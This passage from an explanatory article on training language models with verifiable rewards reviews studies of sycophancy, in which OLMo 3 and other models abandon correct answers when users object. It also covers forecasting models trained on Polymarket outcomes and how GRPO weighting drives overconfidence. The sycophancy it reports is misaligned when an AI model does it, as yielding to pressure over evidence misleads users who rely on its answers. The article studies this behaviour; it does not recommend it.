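The only large change is in OLMo 3's opinions on politics, philosophy and research, which no checker could have scored. This is weak evidence against carry-over, because OLMo 3 deferred to users more on uncheckable questions after training on checkable ones. But this happened in only one of the two models, and the other, Tülu 3, already agreed with the user 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

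On factual questions, RLVR made little difference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and challenged its answers. It gave way 12% of the time after the imitation stage and 32% after the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse responses. The rate then stayed stable through RLVR. Yang and colleagues report much higher rates because their measure of yielding used up to four increasingly forceful objections. In both studies, rewarding correct answers did not undo the habit of abandoning them when challenged.

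Other stages of training seem to matter more. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions and found that most already gave way to users before any of the later training. Starting from the same OLMo 3 base, training the ordinary assistant made the model less likely to abandon an answer under pressure, while training the "Think" reasoning model made it more likely to do so. Both routes also included imitation and preference training, so neither result can be attributed to RLVR.

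Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only to predict text already gave a professor's claim more weight than a claim from an unreliable source, which is a crude way of accounting for source reliability. After later training, most of the models began to give up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones when a user objected and named another answer.

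Under Bayes' rule, whether a model should change its answer after an objection depends on how confident it was. Suppose there are two possible answers and the user is right 80% of the time, so that an objection shifts the odds by a factor of 4. A model that favours its own answer by 2 to 1 should switch, since the odds become 2 to 1 the other way. A model that favours its answer by 99 to 1 should keep it, since the odds are still about 25 to 1 in its favour. The trained models complied with the objection more than they weighed it. Yao and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of RLVR, so their result isn't evidence for or against carry-over.

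### Forecasts and the events that settle them

Forecasts fall between checkable and uncheckable claims because they can be checked only later. In March, a model may have only articles and opinions on whether a mayor will resign by the end of June. By July, the outcome is known and can be used both to anchor the claim and to score everyone who made a prediction in March.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used such outcomes as rewards. The training set combined 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, with about 100,000 questions generated by software. For each question, a 14-billion-parameter model received news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each, because repetition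 led it to memorize the outcomes instead of learning to predict them.

The standard GRPO weights caused trouble here because they divide by the standard deviation, which hides how bad an error was. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 earns 0.01 more. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns 0.19 more, so 0.9 is better on average. But after the division, whichever forecast earned more gets a weight of 1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap. Training then pushes towards certainty nine times out of ten. In Turtel and colleagues' run with the standard weights and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%. Leaving out the division reduced this to 7.9%. A reward that favours honest probabilities can therefore still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it.

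They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

This result is evidence of carry-over, at least between questions of the same general kind. The model had only text about the test questions when it made its forecasts, and training on past outcomes had improved how it used such text. The market's forecasts were still clearly better, so on most questions the model would have done well to repeat the consensus.

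A simulated betting test better shows whether the model added anything to the consensus. Where the market put the chance between 40% and 60%, the trained model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was very confident, betting against it worked no better than chance. The model could therefore improve on an undecided market, but it showed no ability to recognise when a confident market was wrong, which is when a collapsed latent would be most dangerous.

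More recent forecasters search for their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger general model from 2025. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions can't show which is better. If the score was calculated as in Turtel and colleagues' work, both would have done slightly better by always answering 50%. Beating another model is therefore weak evidence of how good a forecast is. These scores also don't show that AI forecasters have become worse since 2025, because the questions were different and may have been harder.

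Searching also makes it easier for a model to find the answer by accident. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on a live stream of questions about events that haven't happened yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) similarly used only questions that resolved after its model had attempted them. Waiting for events limits the amount of training, and the second paper's final training stage had just 680 questions.

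Someone still has to decide how each question turned out. For a share price or a temperature, the answer may come from an exchange's own records or an instrument. For most political questions, it comes from news reports or official statements, which are again human testimony, so strictly speaking the model learns to predict what will be reported. This hardly matters for a resignation or an election, since a false report would soon be exposed. It matters much more for the number of people killed in a remote battle. There, the outlets whose headlines the model reads may also supply the answer used to score its forecast, and a forecast that repeats their mistake will be marked correct.

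An outcome also doesn't settle everything that people argued about beforehand. Suppose some forecasters expect a mayor to resign by the end of June because they think he is ill, and others expect it because they think a scandal is coming. If he resigns, both groups get equal credit, regardless of whether their reasons were right.
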